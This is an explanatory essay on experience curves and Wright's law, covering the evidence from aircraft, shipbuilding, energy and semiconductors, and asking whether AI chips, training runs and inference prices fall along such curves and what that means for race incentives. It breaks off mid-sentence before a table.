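# Experience curves and race incentives in AI development

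## What is an experience curve, and what would it measure in AI?

An experience curve relates the unit cost of a product to the total number of units ever made. In many industries, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An aircraft engineer published the pattern in 1936, and later studies found it in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. Whether anything similar holds for AI depends first on what counts as a unit and as a cost, and there are several candidates for each.

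### From aircraft to business strategy

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, began studying in 1922 how the cost of an aeroplane varies with the number built. His 1936 article, "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", plotted cost and its components against the aeroplane's place in the production sequence. On logarithmic axes the result looked like a straight line, and each doubling of the number built cut the labour needed by about 20%. Wright had little data to support this, even after years of collecting. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of his series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40.

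Wartime production provided a much longer data series. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe (the aircraft without its engines, armament and other government-supplied equipment). By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours. A simple curve fitted to the monthly data shows labour hours per airframe falling 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output.

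The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy founded in 1963, turned this engineering regularity into a business strategy. Its founder, Henderson, recalls in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish its idea from the older "learning curve", which covered only direct labour. One early puzzle was that costs fell at very different rates for monochrome and colour television parts, although the same workers made both in the same factory with the same processes. The main evidence then came from semiconductors. For one group of products, inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 25% each time the industry's accumulated volume doubled.

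By 1968 BCG was claiming that costs fell 20–30% with each doubling of accumulated experience. It said this decline continued without limit and applied to every cost of getting the product to its user, including research, advertising and overhead. It added that the reductions were "not necessarily automatic" and depended on competent management. BCG concluded that a company with a larger market share accumulates experience faster, so its costs fall below its rivals' costs, which helps it keep or enlarge that share. In a later retrospective BCG called this a "self-perpetuating cost advantage".

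The semiconductor data do not fully support that conclusion. Henderson plotted prices against the accumulated volume of the whole industry, but the strategy requires each firm's costs to fall as its own accumulated volume grows. He did have some firm-level evidence, a chart based on the output of individual electrical manufacturers, whose confidential figures had become public through antitrust litigation. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, calls the link between unit cost and cumulative quantity one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that direct evidence does not adequately support the strategic interpretation of it.

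### The formula

The usual mathematical form is a power law:

c(X) = c1 · X^(−b)

Here X is the cumulative number of units, c(X) is the cost of unit number X, c1 is the cost of the first unit, and b is a constant that sets how steeply cost falls. Each time X doubles, the unit cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of X. The learning rate is the proportion by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). It is unrelated to the machine learning training setting of the same name. Wright's law is the claim that an experience curve has this form.

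If the learning rate is 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b ≈ 0.32. After ten doublings, the producer has made 1,024 units, and unit cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level. The first doubling takes one more unit and the tenth takes 512, so costs fall more and more slowly if the producer's rate of output is constant.

Learning rates vary widely between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey in which the vast majority lay between 5% and 40%, or b from about 0.07 to 0.7. For minerals and fossil fuels, b is mostly close to zero, since the world has extracted enormous quantities of them without a significant long-run fall in cost.

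Wright's original curve differs slightly from c(X) because it used the average labour for all aircraft built so far. J. R. Crawford later proposed using the labour for each successive unit, as Colasuonno (1967) explains in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. The two measures give different results for the same production run. In an example from *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the average falls by 10% per doubling. The first 20 units therefore average $90, which means that units 11 to 20 average $80. Two published learning rates are comparable only if both refer to the same kind of cost.

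An experience curve also depends on where counting starts, because a factory that has built a similar aircraft before already has some experience. The Stanford Research Institute proposed replacing X with X + B, where B is the number of units' worth of experience carried over from earlier products. Colasuonno reports that the institute gave up the equation because B was hard to determine. The same difficulty arises with a company that releases a new AI model every few months, since each model may continue the old curve or begin a new one.

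Theory does not require the power law, either. Mishina notes that it was adopted because it was easy to compute and because later studies found that it fit well.

### What else lowers cost

Learning by doing is improvement that comes from producing or operating something, as when workers become quicker or engineers hear from the shop floor which parts are awkward to make. A falling curve does not establish that learning by doing occurred. The causes Wright listed included workers' growing proficiency, the spreading of set-up time over more units, and the use of less skilled labour as tooling improved. Thompson counts only one of Wright's three explanations as unambiguously organizational learning. The other two fit economies of scale equally well.

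Scale is how much a factory makes per month, and experience is how much it has made in total. A plant that delivers hundreds of bombers a month can justify tools and a division of labour that would not be worthwhile for five. In a growing industry monthly and cumulative output rise together, so statistics alone can seldom separate their effects. The two diverged at the end of the B-17 programme, when Boeing cut production after a peak of 362 aircraft in March 1944. By December labour had climbed to 21,357 hours per airframe, even though the cumulative total was still growing. Wright's law cannot account for this rise, because it predicts that labour per airframe falls as cumulative output grows. Lost scale may explain it, though the plant was also converting to a newer bomber at the time.

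Research can cut a company's costs even if the company makes no more units. In practice, savings from research are hard to separate from savings from production experience, because researchers learn what to work on from problems in production. BCG's version of the curve makes them harder to separate by counting research spending among the costs, so a firm that spends more on research and less on labour moves along its curve.

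A producer's inputs can become cheaper without the producer improving anything. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its physical and financial parts. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity, and average efficiency eventually levelled off at 32–34%, a real technical improvement. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend and jumped in 1973–74 with the oil embargo and the expectation of a miners' strike. A curve fitted to total cost would mix technical progress with changes in the price of coal.

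Finally, cost may fall steadily over time, regardless of how much anyone produces. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the best-known example of such a time trend. When output grows exponentially, a time trend and Wright's law fit the data equally well. For example, if cumulative output doubles every year and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by 20% a year, whether it is plotted against time or output. The two accounts diverge only when the growth rate of output changes, and separating them takes tests that go beyond fitting a line. The difference matters when deciding whether to produce more, because extra production lowers costs sooner under Wright's law but has no effect on cost under a pure time trend.

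### Cost and price

Cost is what the producer spends, and price is what the buyer pays. Researchers often have only price data, as BCG did for semiconductors. *The Experience Curve Reviewed*, a 1974 instalment of the firm's series Perspectives, describes two patterns. The prices of integrated circuits and crushed limestone fell in parallel with costs. The prices of gas ranges and the plastic PVC stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped steeply, often because a new competitor forced them down. While prices were flat, costs kept falling and the market leader's margin grew, so a curve drawn through prices would understate learning before the steep drop and overstate it afterward.

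Labour per B-17 airframe fell by 89% between 1941 and 1944, but the price that the government paid fell by only about 40%, from $242,200 for the first aircraft of the main production version to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up most of the total cost, and the aircraft had also improved.

### What to count in AI

This section uses four technical terms. Training is the process of running a model on data and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is using the trained model to produce answers. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, typically a word or part of one. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOP measures how much computation a job takes.

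With these, "production" and "cost" can take at least four meanings:

| What accumulates | What should improve |
|---|---|
| Chips made | Price of a given amount of computation |
| Training runs done | Cost of reaching a given level of performance |
| Tokens served | Price of an answer of a given quality |
| Interactions with users | Quality of the model |

Chips are closest to Wright's aeroplanes because factories make them in countable numbers, but the product changes over time. BCG reports that hard-disk drive costs fell about 50% per doubling between 1980 and 2002, and illustrates this with the cost per gigabyte, which fell from $80,000 in 1984 to $6 in 2001. The cost per drive must have fallen far less, because each drive held much more by the end. Similarly, the price per FLOP and the price per chip can move in opposite directions for AI chips.

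Training runs are harder to count because they differ so much in size. Suppose a developer does ten runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and over that period the cost of reaching some fixed test score falls by 90%. Experience has doubled 3.3 times if it is measured in runs, which gives a learning rate of 50%, but about 30 times if it is measured in FLOP, which gives a learning rate of roughly 7%. The developer's progress is the same in both cases, so a learning rate for AI training means little unless the unit of experience is specified.

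The computing cost of reaching a given performance can be split into factors, as McNerney and colleagues did for coal. It is the number of FLOP required times the price of a FLOP. Algorithmic progress lowers the number required, and better or cheaper chips lower the price. If both halve, the cost falls by three quarters, but the developer's own methods account for only one of the halvings. The other may well reflect learning by doing at the chipmaker. For the developer, it is a cheaper input that is also available to any rival that can buy the same chips.

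For inference, the price per token is easy to observe, but users care about the price of an answer. If the price per token drops by 80% while a newer model writes ten times as many tokens to work through a problem, the answer costs twice as much. The answer may also be better, so any comparison has to hold quality fixed. A fall in price may also reflect a thinner margin or a subsidy rather than a lower cost.

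User interactions fit the formula least well. Deployment experience is what a developer learns from real use of its models (usage data, observed failures, skill in operating the service), and its main benefit may be a better model at the same cost. Model quality has no natural unit like the dollar or the labour hour. Researchers could still test whether the rate of a specific failure falls by a constant percentage each time the number of interactions doubles, but each kind of failure could have a different learning curve.

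The choice among these measures matters for competition because it determines who gains from being early. BCG's 1974 essay describes competitors as "racing each other down the cost curve by accumulating experience". Under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, a firm with four times its rival's cumulative output has 36% lower unit costs if each firm learns only from its own production. If AI works this way, a developer that starts first and serves the most users gains a lead by doing so, and one that holds back gives up experience as well as current sales.

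## Does production itself bring costs down in other industries?

A firm benefits from having more cumulative output than its rivals only if production itself lowers costs. Experience curves fit data from many industries well, but this is weak evidence that production causes costs to fall, because a time trend often fits equally well. Studies that try to separate the causes find that production does lower costs, though usually by less than a simple curve suggests, and that some of the effect comes through research and new equipment.

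### How well the curves forecast

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware, energy and beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the years after it, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

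The six formulas were Wright's law, a pure time trend, Goddard's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Wright's law combined with Goddard's, and Wright's law combined with a time trend. Under Goddard's law, cost depends on current annual output, so all progress comes from scale.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative output carries some information that annual output lacks. But the difference was small, and the database contains few technologies whose annual output fell significantly, which would have provided a better test. The formula that combined experience with a time trend fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They interpreted this as overfitting and as a sign of how hard it is to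 separate learning from outside sources of progress.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison between Wright's law and a time trend on 51 technologies, with most of the data from the same database. Their main tests based each forecast on six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law had an advantage because they gave it the production figures for the years being forecast, while the time trend used only the date. Its forecasts were still only slightly better. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

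Both methods can miss by a lot. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift and tested the model on 53 technologies. In its simplest version, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m yearly changes is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a year's deviation from the trend. The τ term is the accumulation of future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from having misjudged the trend itself, an error that compounds with distance. For solar modules K is about 0.15. A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes then has a standard error of about 1.5 in logarithms, or a factor of 4.6 in either direction. With 40 yearly changes the factor is 2.3. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate, the formula for Wright's law is the same.

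The sample is also biased. The database consists largely of previously published experience curves, and chemicals from BCG's 1972 collection make up a large part of it. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose output was growing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often costs fall with experience across all products.

### Why any steady fall in cost looks like learning

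The near tie between the two laws has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate m, for any reason at all, and cumulative output X grows exponentially at rate g:

c(t) = c0 · e^(−mt)

X(t) = X0 · e^(gt)

The second equation gives the date at which output reaches any level X, which is t = ln(X/X0)/g. Putting that date into the first equation removes time altogether:

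c = c0 · (X/X0)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with exponent b = m/g, and it fits perfectly. Nothing in the derivation says that production affected cost.

If a product's cost falls by 10% a year because of research done elsewhere, while its cumulative output grows by 30% a year, then m = 0.105, g = 0.262 and b = 0.40. Cumulative output doubles every 2.6 years, and in that time cost falls by 24%. An analyst would report a learning rate of 24%, even though the product's makers had learned nothing from making it. If cumulative output had grown by 60% a year, with the same research, the analyst would have reported a learning rate of 14%.

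Real industries come close to this pattern. The solar module records that Lafond and colleagues used cover 41 years in total. Over that period, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318 a year. The first rate is 0.38 times the second. Fitting Wright's law directly also gives 0.38, which corresponds to a learning rate of 23%.

Neoprene rubber and primary magnesium, both from the same data, show how the identity affects comparisons between products. The cost of neoprene fell by about 2% a year and that of magnesium by about 3%. Yet the fitted learning rate is 63% for neoprene and 9% for magnesium, because cumulative output grew by only 1.5% a year for neoprene and by 17% for magnesium. The neoprene figure is high partly because the method assumes that slow-growing products had already been produced in large amounts before the data begin.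 The sevenfold difference in learning rates probably does not mean that neoprene makers learned seven times as well as magnesium makers.

Uneven output could in principle distinguish the two laws, but cumulative production smooths out most of the unevenness. A recession that halves a factory's output for a year hardly changes the growth path of its cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this smoothing. If annual output grows by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output has a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

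A lasting change in the growth of output, such as a sudden acceleration in solar production, would help separate the effect of production from the time trend, but the database of Nagy and colleagues did not contain enough such changes to test this. Magee and others reported in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience had not grown exponentially, which favours the time trend. However, they measured experience by annual patent output, which is closer to a measure of research than of production.

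### Nordhaus's critique

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, goes further and argues that fitted learning rates will generally be too high. His model adds demand to the picture. Let a be the yearly fall in cost that has nothing to do with experience, and b the true experience exponent. Let d be the yearly growth in demand that would occur at constant prices, and ε the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If price equals cost and everything grows exponentially, then

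m = a + b·g

g = d + ε·m

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output measures m/g. Solving the two equations gives

m/g = (a + b·d) / (d + ε·a)

This exceeds the true exponent b by a·(1 − b·ε)/(d + ε·a). The excess is positive whenever there is some outside progress and b·ε is below 1. (If b·ε were above 1, lower costs and higher demand would feed each other without limit.)

Suppose b = 0.15, which is a true learning rate of 10%. Suppose also that costs fall by another 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand grows by 10% a year at constant prices, and ε = 1. The fitted exponent is then 0.065/0.15 = 0.43, which an analyst would report as a learning rate of 26%.

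In this model, reverse causality alone does not cause such errors, although economists often blame it because cheaper goods sell more and so raise cumulative output. When there is no outside progress (a = 0), the formula returns b whatever the elasticity of demand. With outside progress, elastic demand shrinks the overestimate, because output grows faster and the same fall in cost is spread over more doublings. That fits *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues, 2015), which corrected for reverse causality and concluded that the learning rate for solar modules should be revised upward. However, the model has no random shocks. Thompson's 2012 paper simulated costs that depended only on time and persistent shocks, with elastic demand, and the usual regression showed a learning effect even though the simulation included none.

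Including both experience and a time trend in the regression is the obvious remedy, but it can give unstable estimates. When Nordhaus tried it, some of the estimated exponents changed by more than a factor of ten. If experience and time rise together almost perfectly, the regression can't separate their effects, and small quirks in the data determine the estimates. This matters in climate economics, where modelers use learning rates to decide which energy technologies deserve early investment, because an inflated rate makes a technology look like a better investment than it is.

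### War production as a natural experiment

To measure the effect of experience on costs, an economist needs a case where something other than price determined output and where output did not simply grow exponentially. American military production in the Second World War comes close. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight and put speed of delivery ahead of price, so orders rose sharply, levelled off and fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

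Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled three sets of data from this period. One has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft, with some ships and Ford vehicles. Another has unit costs for 523 military products, from all categories of equipment, at an early and a late date. The last consists of price indices for contracts let by branches of the War Department, of which they used seven in the main estimates. They regressed changes in cost on changes in experience, first alone and then with a time trend. Converted from their exponents, the learning rates are:

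| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience still lowers cost after controlling for a time trend, so Sahal's identity does not fully explain the link between the two. But leaving out the trend inflates the estimated learning rate, slightly for labour hours and by well over half for the two broader measures. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered roughly equally.

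Across its full data, the study also found that scale, measured by monthly output, had almost no effect once the regression included experience and time. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and was far lower by the following spring, yet labour hours per car kept falling. At the B-17 plant in Seattle, productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, but Lafond and colleagues note that this pattern does not hold across their data.

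The contract-price estimate is the weakest of the three. It is based on seven series, and the estimated effect of experience disappears if each series is allowed its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide enough to include the original figure. Results also depend on how much each industry had produced before the war, which nobody recorded product by product. Under assumptions the economists considered plausible, the time trend's share could reach about 70%.

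Another limit is that wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in bulk. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright, too, considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Many of the curves that matter to policy today cover a succession of designs, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to those curves. The warning applies to AI developers, who replace their models often.

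In these regressions, "experience" also includes anything besides practice that grows with a particular product's output, such as research prompted by that output. The time trend represents progress that happened regardless of how much of the product anyone made. A manufacturer that had held back production would have missed the cost reductions attributed to experience but still received those attributed to the time trend.

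### Better machines and planned research

The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, were long a standard example of learning by doing. A 1965 study by Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to workers and yards learning from production. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to add data on investment in the yards, which earlier work had lacked. Including these data changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. Lafond and colleagues interpret the result as showing that earlier estimates had greatly overstated learning and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from more capital. Thompson also found that some of the gain came at the expense of quality, which means the labour figures overstate how much the yards learned.

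Capital may account for part of the time trend as well. In a 1993 study of individual plants, Bahk and Gort added a measure of how recent each plant's equipment was, and the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed. This suggests that factories get much of what looks like general progress by buying newer machines. If so, that progress may come from learning by doing at the firms that make the machines.

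New capital cannot explain every productivity gain. At the Horndal iron works in Sweden, output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment. The gain is hard to explain except by people getting better at running the plant. But data from one plant with steady output cannot be used to determine whether the gain depended on tonnes produced or years elapsed.

Research makes it harder than machines do to tell whether production itself lowers costs. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, a 2000 paper by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, examined individual products at a large specialty chemicals maker. According to the wartime study by Lafond and colleagues, the paper found that cost tracked cumulative output most closely in products for which the company had run specific research projects on the production process. The paper's explanation is that past output shapes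 expectations of future output, and future output determines what a cost-saving project is worth. A project that costs $100,000 and saves 10 cents a unit breaks even at a million units, so managers will approve it for a product that sells millions of units but not for one that sells thousands. The best-selling products then become cheaper, and their costs follow an experience curve even if nobody learned anything on the factory floor.

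On this account production still lowers costs, because a firm that expects larger sales does more research. But a firm that expects sales and has the money for research can start the research before it has produced anything. Under strict learning by doing, it would have to make the units first.

### The two-factor curve

Economists who want to measure research separately often use a two-factor experience curve:

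c = c1 · X^(−b) · R^(−s)

Here R is cumulative research, usually measured by spending, and s is its exponent. With output held fixed, each doubling of R cuts cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−s). Including research in the formula does not by itself make the effects of research and output easy to tell apart.

If output grows at rate g and cumulative research at rate h, cost falls at rate m = b·g + s·h. The data supply one equation for two unknowns. Return to the product whose cost falls by 10% a year while its output grows by 30%, and suppose cumulative research grows by 10% a year. All of the following fit equally well:

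| Cost cut per doubling of output | Cost cut per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| 24% | 0% |
| 13% | 32% |
| 0% | 54% |

If the top row is true, a firm should sell as much as it can as early as it can, but if the bottom row is true, it learns nothing from early sales and should spend on research instead.

Only departures from steady growth can decide between the rows, and the two quantities tend to depart from it at the same time. Sales pay for research, and successful research lowers prices, which raises sales. Managers also put research money where they expect sales, as at the chemicals maker. A government that wants a technology may fund laboratories and subsidize buyers in the same years. Research spending is also hard to count, since an engineer who fixes a production problem may appear in the accounts under either research or manufacturing.

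Adding a time trend to studies of renewable energy has had mixed effects. Papineau (2006) found that it greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found similarly large changes in some of their regressions. When they included research, however, the time trend mostly absorbed the effect of research, and the estimate for experience stayed relatively stable.

Technologies that improve before anyone sells them provide a cleaner case, because research accumulates while commercial output stays near zero. Funk and Magee (2015) studied such technologies and, according to Lafond and colleagues, found significant improvements with hardly any accumulated production experience. Production is therefore not necessary for progress, at least early on. These cases do not show what happens after commercial production starts, when problems of yield, reliability and cost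 appear that did not arise in the laboratory.

Another way around the problem is to calculate a product's cost from its engineering. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik did this for solar modules in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), much as an earlier study had split the cost of coal power. They expressed a module's cost in terms of measurable quantities, such as its efficiency, the silicon it uses and the size of the factory, and calculated how much each contributed to the decline in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency contributed the most, almost a quarter of the decline.

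They then assigned each change to research, economies of scale or learning by doing. They found that public and private research contributed most over the whole period, that economies of scale contributed almost as much after 2001, and that learning by doing contributed less. Growing markets still mattered a lot, because they gave firms a reason to do research and build larger factories. Assigning the changes involves some judgement, since research and production experience may both have helped make a cell more efficient. The results still suggest that the 23% learning rate for solar modules measures the combined effect of several causes, and that learning by doing was one of the smaller ones.

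### Where costs fall slowly or rise

Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs rising as production grew. Arnulf Grubler found in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010) that real construction costs rose substantially as France built its reactors, even though the country had unusually good conditions for learning, with centralized decisions, stable regulation and high standardization. A curve fitted to these costs has a negative learning rate.

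Because of Sahal's identity, rising costs need to be interpreted as cautiously as falling ones. The French record shows that any savings from accumulated experience were too small to offset whatever was pushing costs up. It does not prove that building reactors made later ones more expensive, since the designs changed and other costs rose over the same years.

McNerney and colleagues found that the construction cost of American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the rise. A plant built in 1985 needed controls that a plant built in 1965 did not, so it cost more per unit of capacity but was in one respect a better product. In 2017, Dosi and others published a study of firms in India that made no adjustment for quality. They tended to find negative learning rates in sectors that did a lot of research, perhaps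 because there, too, the products got better but cost more to make.

Coal power also shows two reasons why learning can stop lowering costs. The first is physical limits. Typical plant designs have a theoretical maximum efficiency of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other parts bring actual efficiency down to about 0.7 times that, which is close to where the average has been for decades. The second is reliance on a purchased input that does not get cheaper. Even if construction costs resumed their old decline, the electricity could not cost less than the coal used to generate it.

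Learning tends to be steeper for standard products that factories make in large numbers and small units, such as solar modules, than for large power stations assembled on site. Part of the reason is that makers of small units double their experience more times. A country that builds 64 reactors has doubled its experience six times since the first one, while a factory that makes a million panels has doubled its experience about 20 times. If both had a learning rate of 20%, the last reactor would cost 26% as much as the first, and the last panel about 1% as much as the first panel. Small units also let a manufacturer try a change on one batch and use the result in the next, whereas reactor builders may not learn from one project until they have begun several others.

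A product's structure also seems to affect how steeply its costs fall. In a 2011 model by McNerney and others, engineers improve a design by trial and error, one part at a time, but changing a part forces changes in the parts connected to it. The more connections there are, the more parts must improve together, and the less likely that is. As a rough illustration, if each altered part has an even chance of becoming cheaper, a change that affects one part makes it cheaper half the time, while a change that affects six parts makes them all cheaper one time in 64. On this view, a product whose parts engineers can improve separately should have a steeper experience curve than one whose parts all depend on each other.

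Young products have more room for improvement than old ones. Way and colleagues note that experience has a far less evident effect in mature technologies. In the wartime data, contract prices fell in most branches of the War Department but rose for the Quartermaster, which bought clothing and other common goods that industry had produced in bulk before the war. The learning rate was highest in the labour-hours data, which is dominated by aircraft, whose designs were new and whose output was rising rapidly.

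These features are tendencies, and differences between firms can outweigh them. In a 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding, Searle found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship within the same yard. Management quality is one likely reason. Two producers with the same product and cumulative output may therefore have quite different costs.

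## Do computing and AI capability get cheaper along an experience curve?

Computing power and AI capability get cheaper quickly while people use more of them every year, so an experience curve fits both. For AI chips, the implied learning rate is about 26%, close to the 25% that BCG found for semiconductors in the 1960s. For AI capability, it ranges from about 15% to more than 50%, depending on which price is used. These rates do not show that production causes the savings. The timing of the price falls suggests that new chip designs and new models contribute more to the savings than growing output of existing ones.

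### Chips

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research organization Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, so a given amount of computation has become about a third cheaper each year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

If sales grow steadily, cumulative sales grow at the same rate. Sahal's identity then gives the experience exponent:

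b = m/g = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.40 / 0.92 = 0.44

This is a learning rate of 26%. Including 2023, when sales grew about sixfold, raises average growth to about 3.1-fold a year and lowers the learning rate to 22%. Using installed capacity (the chips still in service) instead of cumulative sales would make little difference, because at 2.5-fold annual growth, 84% of all the computing power ever sold is less than two years old.

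The answer changes much more if the unit of experience is a chip rather than an operation. Suppose the average chip becomes 50% faster each year. The number of chips sold then grows only 1.67 times a year, and the price of a chip hardly changes, because the extra speed accounts for nearly all of the gain per dollar. The same sales now produce three different learning rates:

| What gets cheaper | What accumulates | Learning rate |
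|---|---|---|
| An operation | Operations | 26% |
| An operation | Chips | 42% |
| A chip | Chips | About 0% |

A chip factory learns by processing chips, regardless of how fast the chips compute, so chips are the natural unit for measuring learning by doing in manufacturing. In this example, the factory's chips get better each year but no cheaper. The first row is the relevant one for an AI developer, who buys computation and cares little how many chips supply it.

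The timing of the improvement doesn't fit a smooth curve either. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. If cumulative computing power grew sixfold in 2023, as quarterly sales did, a 26% learning rate should have cut the price of computation by more than half that year, but the price barely changed.

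However, costs may have fallen more than prices. In November 2026 Epoch AI was still reporting that demand for AI chips outstripped supply, and a seller with more orders than chips has little reason to pass on savings. BCG saw the same pattern with gas ranges and PVC. A chip designer's own experience also does nothing to lower the price of purchased parts such as memory, just as a power company's experience did nothing to lower the price of coal. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to a May 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

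### Why frontier training runs cost more each year

Training a frontier model has become more expensive even though computation has become cheaper. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. They added the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during each training run, assuming that existing chips lose about 28% of their value each year because of newer hardware.

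On this basis, the cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate based on cloud rental prices was a factor of 2.5. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, although buying the chips and other hardware cost about $800 million.

Epoch AI's dashboard gives a higher current figure of 3.5x per year for growth in training costs, and shows training computation growing 5x per year since 2020. Cost grows more slowly than computation because each FLOP gets cheaper. The ratio of the two growth rates, 1.43, is close to the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar.

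Frontier training runs cost more because they use more computation. If each year algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given performance to a third, and the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 1.49, then repeating last year's model costs 4.5 times less. A developer that instead uses five times as much computation as last year pays 3.4 times as much, and gets a model as good as one that would have taken fifteen times the computation with last year's methods. Frontier developers have chosen to spend their savings on larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

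An experience curve drawn through successive frontier training runs would have a negative learning rate, like the one for French reactors. It would show little about what developers had learned, because each run produces a more capable model than the one before. The 2.4-fold figure also excludes staff costs, so it would miss any savings from researchers becoming more productive with experience. For the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated full development costs, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total.

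Running the best model has also become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of running each record-setting model on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price per token generally fell. Newer models are larger, and they often reach better scores by writing far more tokens.

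### The price of a fixed capability

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Using prices up to early 2025, Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match scores well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. On Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with the fastest falls in the last year of data.

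Epoch AI has since played these figures down in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which points out that the earlier study made no allowance for reasoning models. These models write out long intermediate steps before answering, so they use more tokens per question. The earlier study was also unusually exposed to models that do better on the tests than in real use, because developers had tuned them to the benchmarks or the answers had leaked into their training data. The newer article puts the trend "very roughly" at a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

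One of its examples comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar range with more data. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for that model at the time. They regressed the logarithm of this cost on the model's score and the date, and the coefficient on the date measures how fast a given score gets cheaper. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and they excluded from the main sample any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

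To isolate algorithmic progress, they repeated the regression for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Because many companies can offer the same open-weight model, its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware it runs on. Dividing the price trend for these models by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves the part due to better algorithms. The table gives the factor by which cost fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals:

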